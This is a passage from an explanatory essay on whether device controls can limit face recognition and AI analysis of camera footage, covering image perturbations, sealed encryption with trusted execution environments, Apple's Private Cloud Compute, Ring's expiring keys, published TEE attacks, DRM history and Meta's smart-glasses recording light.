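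Cost is a weaker deterrent to someone who wants one particular person or artist. The Van Gogh test needed only 19 pictures, and a stalker might have a similar number of portraits. *Protego* (2025) argues that a large face search engine could not practically label the pictures by hand that it would need to retrain its recogniser to resist protection. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues needed labels only for a public collection of celebrities, and their recogniser then resisted protection on other people's pictures too. They concede that a tool might prevent this by altering each user's pictures in a different, secret way. Nobody had built one at the time, and a collector could still keep the pictures until a better model appeared.

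### Fixing the alteration at the factory

If a camera alters every picture, nobody has to remember to run a program, as Fawkes users do, and the camera outputs no unaltered original that could leak. An app that reads directly from the camera also gets the altered version, which is the main reason *CamPro* puts the protection in the camera. The woman in the doorway would benefit without knowing about the protection, but only in footage from that camera.

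Ordinary portraits of her elsewhere would not defeat this protection as they defeat Fawkes, because the recogniser in CamPro's tests already had an ordinary picture of everyone. When the attacker added altered versions of those pictures for comparison, accuracy rose only from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that people who alter their appearance at the moment of recognition have an advantage because they can respond to a recogniser that already exists. A camera with fixed settings lacks this advantage. The recogniser's builder can study the settings and retrain, while the camera keeps producing the same kind of picture for ten years. Anyone who saved the footage can also try each new model on it.

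The builder can buy the same camera and study its design. If every unit has the same settings, a recogniser trained on pictures from one would work on pictures from all of them, which security engineers call a class break. The manufacturer could give each unit different settings, but it would then have to check that person detection still worked with every setting. Different settings would also not stop the shop owner, who can film staff she knows with her own camera and train a recogniser on that footage.

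The manufacturer could instead replace the settings whenever a new recogniser defeated them. This would protect only new footage, and it would require some way to change the settings after the sale, whereas CamPro proposes that the camera's firmware block access to them so that nobody can switch the protection off. CamPro also reports producing the same effect on eight Android phones through the ordinary camera software, but without the manufacturer's privileges needed to lock it in place. Anyone who controlled the camera software on those phones could have restored the normal colours.

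## Encrypting data and releasing it only to approved software

A camera like CamPro's still produces a picture that software can read, so its protection weakens as recognisers improve. Encryption avoids this problem because even a better recogniser cannot read the footage without the key. But anyone with an ordinary key can decrypt the file and use it for any purpose. The shop owner with the key to the doorway footage can count visitors, search for faces or sell the footage to a company that trains image generators.

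Sealing encrypts data and releases the key only to software that passes attestation. It is an attempt to allow some uses of the data while preventing others. For example, the owner can receive a count from the footage without ever holding a readable copy. Unlike signatures, permission marks, blurring and perturbations, sealing makes access to the readable data conditional on an approved use.

### How a sealed recording opens

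A server has to process the footage without revealing it to the server's operator. Intel, AMD and other chipmakers sell processors with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area designed to prevent the operator from reading or changing its contents. The processor encrypts this area's data before moving it to main memory, and it can produce a signed record identifying the software loaded there (attestation).

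Suppose the doorway camera seals its footage and the owner wants to know how many people were in the 9:14 frame.

1. The camera encrypts the frame with a new key. It sends the encrypted frame to a server and the key to a key service, a separate program that releases keys according to a written policy.
2. The server loads a counting program into its TEE. The processor computes a hash of the loaded software, which engineers call the measurement. Here it begins 5d41.
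3. Inside the TEE, the program generates its own pair of keys. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the program's public key and a random number that the key service has just sent. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
4. The key service checks the signature and the chipmaker's certificate, which together show that a genuine processor made the report. It then looks for 5d41 in the policy, which lists the software that may open this camera's footage.
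5. If 5d41 is on the list, the key service encrypts the frame's key with the program's public key. The server's operator can copy this message but cannot read it, because the matching private key never leaves the TEE.
6. The program decrypts the frame, counts three people, sends out the number 3 and erases the frame and the key.

If the owner adds a line of code that saves each face, the software's measurement changes, for example to 9b74, and the key service does not release the key. Without the key, she has only encrypted data, whereas she could ignore a permission mark.

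### Trusted sensors

The idea grew out of work on a different problem, which was that phone owners could easily fake a location or alter a photograph before sending it to a service. *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* (2010), by Stefan Saroiu and Alec Wolman of Microsoft Research, proposed two designs for making sensor readings trustworthy. Both used a trusted platform module, a chip that stores keys and records the software a computer has loaded. One design needed no other hardware but was less secure than the other. Apple Reference Image also protects the recipient of a picture from a dishonest sender.

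Two years later, *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (Liu, Saroiu and colleagues, 2012) defined two operations. The first, sensor attestation, signs a reading together with the sensor's settings and ties the signature to the software that produced it. The settings are included because some GPS units have a simulation mode, and a signature on a simulated position would be misleading.

The second operation, sensor seal, encrypts a secret and releases it only if a sensor reading satisfies a rule. The team's TrustedDrive application opened part of a computer's storage only when GPS placed the computer in an approved area, such as an employer's premises. With sealed footage, by contrast, the sensor's recording is the secret, and the recipient's software has to satisfy the rule. The team took its operations from existing trusted computing systems, which could restrict data to one program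 chosen in advance.

Liu and colleagues sketched an interface for a trusted camera but built only the GPS version. It protected against malicious software on the phone, but they did not try to defend against physical tampering with the hardware or side channels, which are indirect signals, such as timing, that can reveal a secret. They also pointed out that someone can use a cigarette lighter to make an untampered thermometer give a misleading reading.

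### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute, the service that develops Apple's reference images, applies the same principle to AI. Apple introduced it in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's description at launch, the phone does the job of the key service. It checks the servers' attestations against a public log of software releases and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can read it.

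Apple sets five requirements for the service. "Stateless computation" means a server uses the data only to answer the request, then keeps nothing. "Enforceable guarantees" rely on the system's design rather than on staff following rules. "No privileged runtime access" rules out special access to running servers, even for engineers dealing with a fault. "Non-targetability" means an attacker cannot single out one person's requests without attacking the whole system. "Verifiable transparency" lets outside researchers check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

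Until June 2026, all of this ran on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. Apple then extended the service to Google Cloud for its largest models, which it built with technology from Google's Gemini. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists the hardware as Nvidia graphics processors, Intel processors with a TEE called TDX, and Google's Titan security chip.

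Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several measures to make up for the loss of direct control. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation must rest on at least two independent manufacturers, so a forged report from one is not enough to pass. Attestation also covers the software that manages the server, as well as the program in the TEE. The keys are kept in a separate protected machine that receives no outside input. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

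### What the user still has to trust

Apple alone approves the software. If it approved and published a release that secretly kept people's requests, their phones would accept it. Researchers could discover this by examining the published files, but perhaps only after the servers had processed many requests. Apple also publishes an Ernst & Young audit report, *SOC 3* (2026), on its controls over how it sets up the service. The latest report covers the year to 30 April 2026, which ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud.

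The user also relies on the chipmakers, who design the TEE and certify the keys that sign its reports. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE for cloud servers, the user must trust AMD, its firmware and the cryptography, and must trust whoever physically hosts the server not to attack the hardware. The user does not have to trust the hypervisor, the software that divides one server among several customers, or the employees who run it. In most clouds a single company runs the hypervisor and hosts the server, so the design is meant to protect the user from that company's software and the staff who run it, but not from a physical attack by the same company.

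Attestation may also fail to show which machine is receiving the user's data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could divert the connection, so that a customer who had checked a legitimate server sent data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp.

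### Attacks by people who can touch the server

In October 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeated the main server TEEs by tampering with a machine's memory hardware. Two of them, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on servers with an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reports that the third, TEE.fail, worked on the newer type and therefore on the latest TEEs from Intel and AMD.

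In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) spent less than $1,000 on second-hand equipment for a type of setup that earlier work had estimated would cost about $170,000. They extracted secret attestation keys from Intel machines that still had Intel's highest trust status. With such a key, they could sign a false report that a program was running inside a TEE. They also ran unprotected AI workloads that still passed Nvidia's attestation checks. On AMD machines, they recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to stop a related kind of attack.

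Someone with a stolen attestation key could send the doorway camera's key service a forged report listing measurement 5d41. The service would then release the frame's key to an ordinary computer, whose operator could view the frame and process it with any software. The forger could repeat this from any machine until the chipmaker revoked the stolen key. Revocation would not recover footage already decrypted.

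In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a fourth attack, which used a small, cheap device to make a server read old data as if it were current. The attack interfered with protected machines on both Intel and AMD hardware, and on Intel's TDX it also let the researchers forge attestation reports.

In its advisory on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of its TEE. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to an earlier report from a group that included KU Leuven researchers. Intel's guarantees also exclude attacks that need physical access.

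This position partly reflects how companies use the product. A cloud customer mainly fears other customers, remote intruders and employees with administrative access, and building security keeps most other people away from the machines. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that a TEE.fail attacker must also control the server's operating system. A stranger would struggle to do that and install hardware in a well-run data centre, but an insider might manage both.

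Another reason is speed and memory size. An earlier Intel design for personal computers resisted this kind of attack but protected only 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel gave up some safeguards against anyone who can watch or replay the memory's contents. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says it cannot fix its current processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic for now. AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to some chips (Amir, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, 2026), but apparently to its Versal line and not its server processors.

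The server's location therefore matters greatly for a sealed camera. If the approved counting program runs on a machine in the shop's back room, the owner, whom the seal is supposed to restrict, has unlimited physical access to it. Running it in a distant data centre keeps her away from the hardware, but visitors then depend on the data centre's operator. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine that passed attestation. Some of those networks now also check that a machine is in a secure cloud or on a list of known processors. Apple's ledger of Google machines could serve a similar purpose.

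Physical access is not always necessary. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious cloud operator could reconstruct what users had typed to AI models running inside Intel's TDX. The operator could do this without decrypting the protected memory, by inferring the words from the program's pattern of memory use as it converted them into numbers for the model. Intel's guarantees also exclude side channels like this one. The team rewrote the conversion step so that its memory pattern no longer depends on the words, and found the slowdown acceptable.

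Apple, Google and other companies were warned in November 2025. In its June announcement, Apple mentions side channels and says it does not rely on TEEs alone to prevent them. Apple's attestation covers the server's management software, so a server should fail the check if its operator replaced that software with a spying version.

### Home cameras that keep the key from their maker

A simpler approach is to give no server the key. Since 2021, Amazon's camera company Ring has offered end-to-end encryption, under which only the customer's phones and other enrolled devices can decrypt video. Ring stores the files but cannot open them, so AI on its servers cannot analyse them.

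Customers who switch on Ring's end-to-end encryption lose features including person detection, video search, written video descriptions and Familiar Faces, which recognises people the owner has named, according to Ring's British help page *Using video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)*. Ring has since replaced this version in the United States, according to its page *Using legacy video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)*. The new version restores round-the-clock recording but still excludes every feature that requires Ring to process decrypted video.

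In a narrow sense, this is the clearest case of a device control limiting AI. Ring (2025) told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that Familiar Faces runs in Ring's cloud. Encrypting the doorway camera's video therefore stops Ring from recognising the woman, and would also stop a hacker or employee who copied Ring's files from doing so. But few cameras may have encryption switched on. Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* criticises Ring for leaving it off by default and never mentioning it during setup.

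Encryption still allows some smart features, and Consumer Reports points to rival products that combine the two. A camera or a hub in the home can analyse the video before encrypting it, if it has enough computing power.

End-to-end encryption also does not restrict the owner, who can decrypt a clip, download it and upload it to any face recognition service. Police cannot get readable video from Ring, even with a legal order, but Consumer Reports notes that they can serve the order on the owner instead.

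### Ring's keys that expire after a day

In August 2026, Ring announced a new default between full access and none. Ring's white paper *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) describes the system, which the company abbreviates as TAKE. Ring began introducing it in September. It is one of the closest things on the market to a sealed camera.

Newer models encrypt video before it leaves the camera, with a key that changes every five minutes. A key service on Amazon's cloud holds Ring's copy of the keys inside a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's form of TEE. It can unlock its stored secrets only after attesting that it is running the exact software Ring has approved. If the owner has turned on video search, the key service gives the search program the key for the five-minute period that includes 9:14.

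But the search program then decrypts the video outside the enclave. From that point, only access rules, logging and software designed to discard the key after use protect the video. Ring says it is exploring whether to release keys only to services that run in an enclave and can attest to it, which would keep this decryption inside an enclave too.

After 24 hours, the key service overwrites each secret with the output of a one-way function, which nobody can feasibly reverse, and it keeps no backups. If the owner stores 60 days of video, Ring can open only one day of it without her help. A tool that Ring launches next year could not search this year's footage unless the owner's app supplied the keys. The app sends them only after she does something that needs them, such as playing an old clip.

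| | Previous default | TAKE | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can decrypt stored video | Owner and Ring | Owner, and Ring for 24 hours | Owner only |
| Ring's cloud AI features | Available | Available | Unavailable |
| Ring running new AI on last year's video | Possible | Only if the owner's app supplies keys | Impossible without a copy from the owner |

Older cameras cannot encrypt video themselves. Under TAKE, Ring encrypts their footage when it reaches the company's servers, so Ring briefly has an unencrypted copy.

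The 24-hour limit applies to keys, so the results of analysis can last longer. If Ring's software writes a caption at 9:15 describing a woman in a red coat, deleting the key the next day does not delete the caption. The white paper sets no time limit for captions, search indexes or face profiles, and it never mentions training. Ring promises to use the keys only for features active on the customer's account, which on a plain reading excludes training a general model. An explicit rule would still be useful, because in 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring of training algorithms on customers' videos without their consent, as the Mozilla Foundation's review recounts.

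### Who writes the policy

The rules for each Ring camera are part of the encryption system. Only the customer's apps can add Ring's cloud to the group of devices that receive keys or remove it from the group. The owner can therefore deny Ring's cloud the keys, but has to rely on an app that Ring writes.

Ring also writes the camera's firmware and approves the software that the key service must attest to running. Amazon owns both Ring and the cloud division that built the enclaves, so a customer who distrusts Amazon has no independent party to rely on. In Apple's Google Cloud system, Apple, Google, Intel and Nvidia each control a different part, and forged attestation could expose the most sensitive components only if two manufacturers failed together.

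A company can also remove a privacy protection by changing its policy, without anyone breaking the encryption. Some of Amazon's Echo speakers had a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker convert speech into text itself and send Amazon only the text. In March 2025, Amazon emailed people who used the setting to say that it would end on 28 March and that their recordings would then go to its cloud. Amazon said its new generative AI features needed the cloud's computing power. It promised to delete these customers' recordings after processing them, but the speaker would no longer keep the recordings from reaching Amazon.

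Sealing data could prevent such a change from applying to earlier recordings by tying each recording to the policy in force when the camera made it. Ring's end-to-end encryption already works in a similar way. If the owner switches it off, Ring's cloud receives keys only for new video and still cannot decrypt the earlier recordings.

A permanently fixed policy would block security repairs, though. If researchers found a flaw in counting program 5d41, the repaired program would have a different measurement, so the key service would not release keys to it but would keep releasing them to the flawed version. Somebody therefore needs the power to update the list of approved programs, and could use that power to add a face recogniser. The designer could require a second signature for updates, perhaps from a regulator or a staff representative. That would make it harder to change the list quietly,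 but it would also delay urgent repairs.

None of these systems gives the people in the picture a say in how it is used. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked whether Ring would seek consent from anyone except the camera's owner, Ring answered that an in-app message reminds customers to follow laws that may require consent. The key service could in principle require the woman's permission before releasing a key, but it would first have to identify her, which she might be trying to avoid.

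### Approved software and unapproved purposes

Attestation shows which code a server loaded, but not whether that code is free of mistakes or what it is for. The key service will accept a face recogniser named "visitor counter" if somebody puts its measurement on the list. Someone has to read the code before approving it, and then check that the program on the server was built from that code. Apple's practice of publishing its software for inspection helps, but only if competent people inspect it.

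General-purpose models make approval harder. A counting program can only count, but a vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, can count the people at 9:14, describe the woman's clothes or guess her mood. The measurement is the same for all three tasks because the model and its software don't change. To limit the model to counting, the policy would have to approve a program that always sends it the same question and accepts only a number as the answer.

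Private Cloud Compute cannot impose that restriction, because people use it for open-ended requests. Its guarantees keep requests secret from Apple and Google. If a man photographs the woman in the doorway and asks the service to describe her, his request stays secret, but her only protection is that the servers do not keep her picture.

A count can reveal when someone arrived, as it does for an employee who opens the shop alone. Hourly totals prevent this only if the owner cannot request counts for other periods. If she requests the count for 9:00 to 9:14 and gets 11, then requests 9:00 to 9:15 and gets 12, she knows that one person arrived in the last minute.

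Liu and colleagues faced a similar problem with their trusted GPS, whose accurate positions could expose the device owner's movements. They added random noise to its answers using differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting how much an answer can reveal. For a count of visitors, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the designer chooses. Any answer is then at most e^ε times as likely if the woman visited as if she stayed at home. With ε at 0.5, the count is wrong by 2 on average and any answer is at most 1.65 times as likely, so the count would reveal very little about one visitor.

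The protection weakens as the owner asks more questions, because the owner can average out the noise. After ten such questions about the same period, the limit rises to e^5, or about 148 times, which offers little protection. The approved program would therefore have to count the owner's questions and eventually stop answering. It would also have to protect the count, since an attack like DDRop, which makes a server read old data as current, might reset it to an earlier value.

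## Can any device bind the person who receives the data?

A sealed camera can give a shop owner only a count of customers, but most device controls still leave someone with a picture that software can read. Film studios and record labels had a similar problem in the 1990s. They wanted customers to play films and music without copying them, much as a shopper might let the owner count her but not identify her. Several security researchers argued that no device could allow one use and prevent the other, and much of their reasoning also applies to cameras.

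### The argument from copy protection

The argument has three premises:

1. Data is useful only if it becomes readable somewhere, to a person or to software.
2. Whoever holds a readable copy can process it however they like.
3. Anyone set on an unwanted use can choose a device without the control.

If all three are true, a device control binds only the people who are willing to accept it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier set out much of this around 2000 in *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*, an essay on his website. He discussed expiring email, rights-management software and online games, all of which depend on a program that runs on the recipient's computer but enforces somebody else's rules. He objected that the recipient controls the computer, so an expert can find the code that enforces the rule, disable it, and turn the method into a tool that anyone can use. Schneier thought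 almost any protection would stop an average user but none would stop an expert, so a lot depended on how easily the expert's method could spread.

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft researchers, reached a similar conclusion. It assumed that a few users would always obtain a popular work in a form they could copy, that people would copy it if they found it interesting, and that fast networks connected them. Under those assumptions, one unprotected copy was enough to supply everybody. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, called this "break once, infringe anywhere" in *DarkNet*, a 2002 post on his blog, Freedom to Tinker. He added that independent experts, such as Schneier, had agreed on the point for years. Godwin, in *What Every Citizen Should Know About DRM*, thanks an informal group of experts that included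 Felten, Schneier and the cryptographer Matt Blaze.

Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to works that a company distributes to thousands or millions of people, and excluded personal secrets. Millions of people may want the same film, but hardly anyone wants the 9:14 frame from the doorway camera, so a leaked copy harms the woman without setting off mass copying. For cameras, the comparable danger is a class break, in which a way to make one privacy camera output unblurred faces would work for every owner of that model. Nikon suspended its entire signing service because of one security flaw.

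### DVDs, cables and screens

The film industry scrambled DVDs and gave licensed players the keys to unscramble them. After a maker of player software failed to hide its key properly, programmers released DeCSS in October 1999, which removed the scrambling from any film. The industry could not replace all the discs and players that people already owned. Biddle and colleagues treat the system as a model case of a design in which a single break defeats the protection for everyone. The code spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although in principle US law made it a crime to develop such a program. Schneier concluded that secure hardware might delay professional pirates by a few years, but that a system that also allowed a software player would fail within weeks.

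Intel developed High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) to encrypt video on its way from a player to a television. Cryptographers warned in 2001 that the design was weak, and in September 2010 somebody published the master key, which Intel confirmed was genuine. Anyone could then create device keys that looked legitimate, although later versions of HDCP use different keys. The industry can revoke a compromised device's keys, but this does not help much against an attacker who can make new ones. A camera maker that certified all its units with a single key would face the same problem if that key leaked.

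Even if the encryption had survived, viewers could have copied a film from the screen. Engineers call this the analog hole. Anyone can re-record whatever a device shows or plays because, as eWeek put it, any system must eventually expose readable text, audible sound or visible images. Biddle and colleagues estimated in 2002 that a capture card costing about $100 was enough to copy and share programmes from a cable or satellite subscription. A US bill introduced in 2005 would have required video equipment to detect protection signals in analogue video, but Congress never passed it.

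The analog hole is a bigger problem for cameras than for films. A film pirate needs a copy that people will enjoy watching, whereas face recognition can work with much less detail. Han and colleagues rebuilt recognisable faces from the embeddings of pictures only 112 pixels wide. If the approved program for a sealed camera shows a security guard the 9:14 frame, the guard can photograph the screen with a phone, and the new picture has no seal. If the program shows only the number 3, the guard gains nothing by photographing it. Useful data must become readable somewhere, but the readable part need not include a face. The analog hole is therefore a minor problem for a sensor that releases only a count, provided the sensor works as its maker describes.

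### Marks that every player would have to obey

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, tried to control music that customers could already hear. It planned to hide a watermark in recordings. Compliant players would reject a watermarked song if compression had damaged it, since the damage suggested that the song had been copied from the internet. In September 2000, SDMI invited the public to try to remove four kinds of watermark within about three weeks. Contestants received a few music samples and could submit altered files for checking, but they got no documentation or access to the software.

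In *Reading Between the Lines*, Craver, McGregor and colleagues, including Felten, report defeating all four watermarks. They point out that SDMI gave them less information than a pirate would have had. Some people questioned whether the altered music still sounded good enough, but the team was confident that it could improve the quality. The researchers gave up a possible cash prize because accepting it would have meant keeping their findings confidential. Felten (2001) announced in April that they would not present the paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh as planned. They presented it in August, but IT World Canada reported that Felten considered this only a partial victory because the organisations that had tried to suppress the paper would probably continue their efforts.

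A watermarking company drew a different lesson in a reply to Felten that Salon (2002) published. It said SDMI's mistake was that "it tried to make an authentication tool into a copy prevention tool". If the company was right, watermarks could still help to prove where a recording came from. Camera signatures are also authentication tools.

Biddle and colleagues also argued that a player that looks for watermarks and rejects some files is less useful to its owner than one that accepts everything, so companies would be unlikely to sell many unless a law required them. The same is true of a camera that restricts its owner, since a shop owner would be paying for a restriction that benefits visitors.

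The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to solve this problem for television. In 2003 it ordered makers of digital receivers to comply, from July 2005, with a "broadcast flag", a marker in the signal indicating that copying should be limited. The broadcasts themselves were unencrypted, so the flag was much like a permission mark with a legal duty attached. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in May 2005, before it took effect, holding that the FCC could regulate the transmission of a programme but not what a receiver does with it afterwards. Nobody therefore found out whether the flag would have worked, though it would have had no effect on receivers already in people's homes.

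### People who did not choose the camera

Someone who plans an unwanted use can avoid a camera's controls by buying a different camera, but only before the recording is made. A hacker who copies a shop's files, a platform that wants to analyse last year's video and a police officer who arrives after a burglary all have to use whatever the original camera produced. Once its keys have expired, Ring cannot go back and film the same visitors with another device. A control can therefore bind people who never agreed to it, if someone else chose the device.

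Someone who holds the footage cannot always read it. Schneier described how some game companies dealt with cheating by holding tournament finals at trade shows, on computers they trusted. A sealed camera whose footage can be opened only in a distant data centre takes the same approach, but visitors then have to trust whoever runs the data centre.

Processing a readable picture gets easier every year for anyone who has it. The expert Schneier describes had to write a tool before ordinary users could defeat a protection, but Pleimling and colleagues defeated several image protections with ordinary editing models that anyone could use.

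### Why copiers detect banknotes

Many colour copiers will not copy banknotes because they detect a small pattern of rings that central banks have printed on many notes since the 1990s. In 2004, Adobe acknowledged that its image editor, Photoshop, also detected banknotes. Photoshop used a separate system, which a group of central banks supplies to software and hardware makers, who adopt it voluntarily. Most users of these products never chose the control, and many do not know about it. Copy protection for films and music has never worked comparably well for as long.

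It is hard to tell how much counterfeiting the detectors have prevented, because no public figures seem to show how many fakes people would have made without them. The detectors did not end counterfeiting with home equipment. According to the US Secret Service, notes made with digital printers rose from under 1 per cent of the counterfeit dollars passed in the United States in the mid-1990s to more than half by the 2010s. But printers and scanners also became much cheaper and better during those years. A determined counterfeiter could also choose software that does not check for banknotes.

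Several circumstances probably helped banknote detection work. Central banks design the notes, so they can add a pattern that machines can easily detect. A few companies make most colour copiers and the leading image software, and they lose little by cooperating, because hardly any customer has a good reason to print a full-size copy of a note. Counterfeiting is a serious crime that police investigate, and shopkeepers can check a note's paper, watermark and hologram. The detector therefore only has to discourage casual counterfeiters, leaving the rest to police and shopkeepers.

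Faces have almost none of these features. They carry no standard pattern, and they appear in billions of pictures that people have good reasons to copy and edit. Many companies and volunteers publish recognition software, and some uses of it are legal. A match also faces no check like the shopkeeper's, because a stalker who learns a woman's name does not need anyone else to accept it.

A badge could signal cameras not to record its wearer. Manufacturers would have to agree on the pattern and build in a detector, but a camera that blurs some people is less useful to its owner than one that records everyone. The few large companies that offer AI models online could more easily agree not to name strangers in photographs, but their agreement would not cover models that people run on their own computers.

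### The light on Meta's glasses

Meta's smart glasses are a current test of whether a manufacturer can bind the person wearing its device. Collins (2026) reports in *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me* that EssilorLuxottica, Meta's manufacturing partner, sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025. A small white light blinks while the wearer takes a photo or video. The light only informs bystanders, but Meta also restricts the wearer by disabling the camera if the glasses detect that something is covering the light.

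Some owners paid to get around this. 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* described a hobbyist who had a growing list of customers in October 2025. Android Authority reported that by June 2026, sellers on Facebook Marketplace, which Meta runs, were offering a similar service for about $100. Techwalla's *Ray-Ban Meta Recording Light Removal* reported such sellers in at least 30 US states, and described a test by IPVM, which reviews surveillance equipment, in which modified glasses still recorded without any visible sign.

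In July, Meta announced an update that shuts off the camera if the glasses detect that someone has tampered with or destroyed the light (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). BGR's *Meta Is Disabling Cameras For Smart Glass Modders* reports that the update is mandatory and that Meta says it is working to remove adverts for the modification. IPVM ran its test before this update, so its result does not show whether the update works. In August, Meta began fixing another gap that had let people keep filming with the light covered. *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Meta's vice-president for wearables expects to need further updates.

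Most buyers probably leave the light alone. But if one buyer in 200 disabled it, 35,000 of the pairs sold in 2025 would record without warning.

Even a working light may not warn bystanders. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, cites a study by the German organisation HateAid in which 61 per cent of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal and about 65 per cent could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. Kimery (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters*, reports that AI can use the camera to analyse the wearer's surroundings without turning on the light. A bystander may therefore be warned when the wearer saves a video but not when a model interprets the scene.

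Wearers can also identify strangers without Meta's help. Collins describes two Harvard students who did this in 2024 by combining the glasses with a public face search engine and online databases. They found people's names, workplaces, relatives and home addresses, and in several cases confirmed the details by talking to the people they had identified.

Meta has also worked on its own face recognition. In June 2026, WIRED reported finding code for a feature called NameTag in the app that accompanies the glasses. Horne (2026) says in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that Meta had added core components as early as January but did not appear to have enabled them. The app was on more than 50 million phones by September, according to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026). Meta designed NameTag to turn each face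 into a biometric signature and compare it with signatures stored on the wearer's phone.

Meta called the feature "purely exploratory" and removed the code a day after WIRED's report. Quintin and Alajaji credit the public outcry for the removal in *VICTORY* (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026). Constantin reports in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) that Meta denied the timing was related.

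The dispute continued into the autumn. *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026) describes a lawsuit accusing Meta of extracting biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photographs for the glasses. *Norway Considers Ban On Meta Glasses' New Facial Recognition Features* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Norway was considering restrictions because of concern about face recognition. Removing the code from the app did not change the glasses, so Meta could presumably restore the feature in a later update.

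### Ten pictures out of 200

Even a control that almost always works may protect some people very little. If cameras, phones and glasses capture 200 images of a woman in a year, and controls prevent face recognition on 95 per cent of them, ten images can still be used to recognise her.

If a recogniser has an independent 30 per cent chance of matching each of the ten images the controls miss, the chance of at least one match is about 97 per cent (1 − 0.7^10). If the controls work on 99 per cent of the year's 200 images, they miss two, and the chance of a match is still 51 per cent. To keep the yearly risk to about 5 per cent, the controls could miss only one image every six years, which means working on more than 99.9 per cent of them.

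A shop owner counting visitors can easily tolerate the same failure rate. If the counter misses 5 per cent of 12,000 visits in a year, the total is wrong by 600, and the owner still knows how busy the shop was. A developer training an image generator would also manage, because a control that blocked 95 per cent of the 12.8 billion pictures in a collection the size of CommonPool would leave 640 million available.

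Coverage of 95 per cent still makes the woman much harder to track. If a recogniser matches three of the ten images, somebody knows where she was on three occasions out of 200, which is probably too few to reveal her weekly routine. With no controls, the same recogniser would match about 60. But 95 per cent coverage does very little to prevent her from being identified once.

The calculation assumes that the missing 5 per cent is random, which is optimistic. People who want to identify strangers are more likely than others to buy an unrestricted camera or disable a light. If a former partner wearing modified glasses follows the woman, the working controls on nearly all the other cameras in town do not help her. The images also accumulate, so after five years the ten pictures have become 50, and her face may not have changed much.

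### Friction, defaults and law

A defender of device controls can accept that experts will get around them but argue that most people leave default settings alone and will not pay a stranger to modify their glasses. Freedom to Tinker made a related point about music CDs. Copy protection could not keep songs off file-sharing networks, because one unprotected copy was enough, so the record label could realistically aim only to stop customers from casually copying discs.

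DVDs provide some evidence for this reply. The scrambling was broken in 1999, yet Biddle and colleagues wrote three years later that protected DVDs had succeeded "beyond the wildest expectations of the industry". The law helped to keep copying inconvenient. 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software, closed in 2004 after US courts ruled against it, and in 2009 a federal judge stopped RealNetworks from selling a similar product. Free programs were still available to people who looked for them. But films were also protected by their large file sizes when home connections were slow, so the scrambling and the law were not the only reasons for the success.

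Music is weaker evidence. Biddle and colleagues predicted that a seller competing with free copies would probably earn more from unprotected files, because protection made the legal product worse. By 2009, the major labels had largely stopped requiring copy protection on songs sold through Apple's iTunes store. Friction works only if customers put up with it. A shop owner who cannot review footage of a burglary on her restricted camera may replace the camera.

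Friction does more against mass surveillance than against a person who has already picked a target. Biddle and colleagues thought that companies posed less of a threat than consumers because companies mostly try to stay legal and will police their own networks. A stalker needs only one camera, but a face search company that wanted footage from 10,000 doorways would need the cooperation of thousands of owners, and its lawyers, investors and customers could object. If only 5 per cent of owners changed a restrictive default, the company would have 500 doorways and a much less valuable product.

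A device or platform can also make misuse easier to trace without trying to prevent it. Biddle and colleagues discuss marking each buyer's copy of a film differently so that investigators can identify the source of a leak. They considered this technically easier than watermarks that every player must detect, because the seller can keep the method secret. But someone with several copies could combine them to damage the marks, and a statistical match might not convince a court. A camera platform could similarly mark each clip that a customer downloads. The mark might discourage an employee from leaking a clip, but it would not reveal that the employee had run a face search on their own computer.

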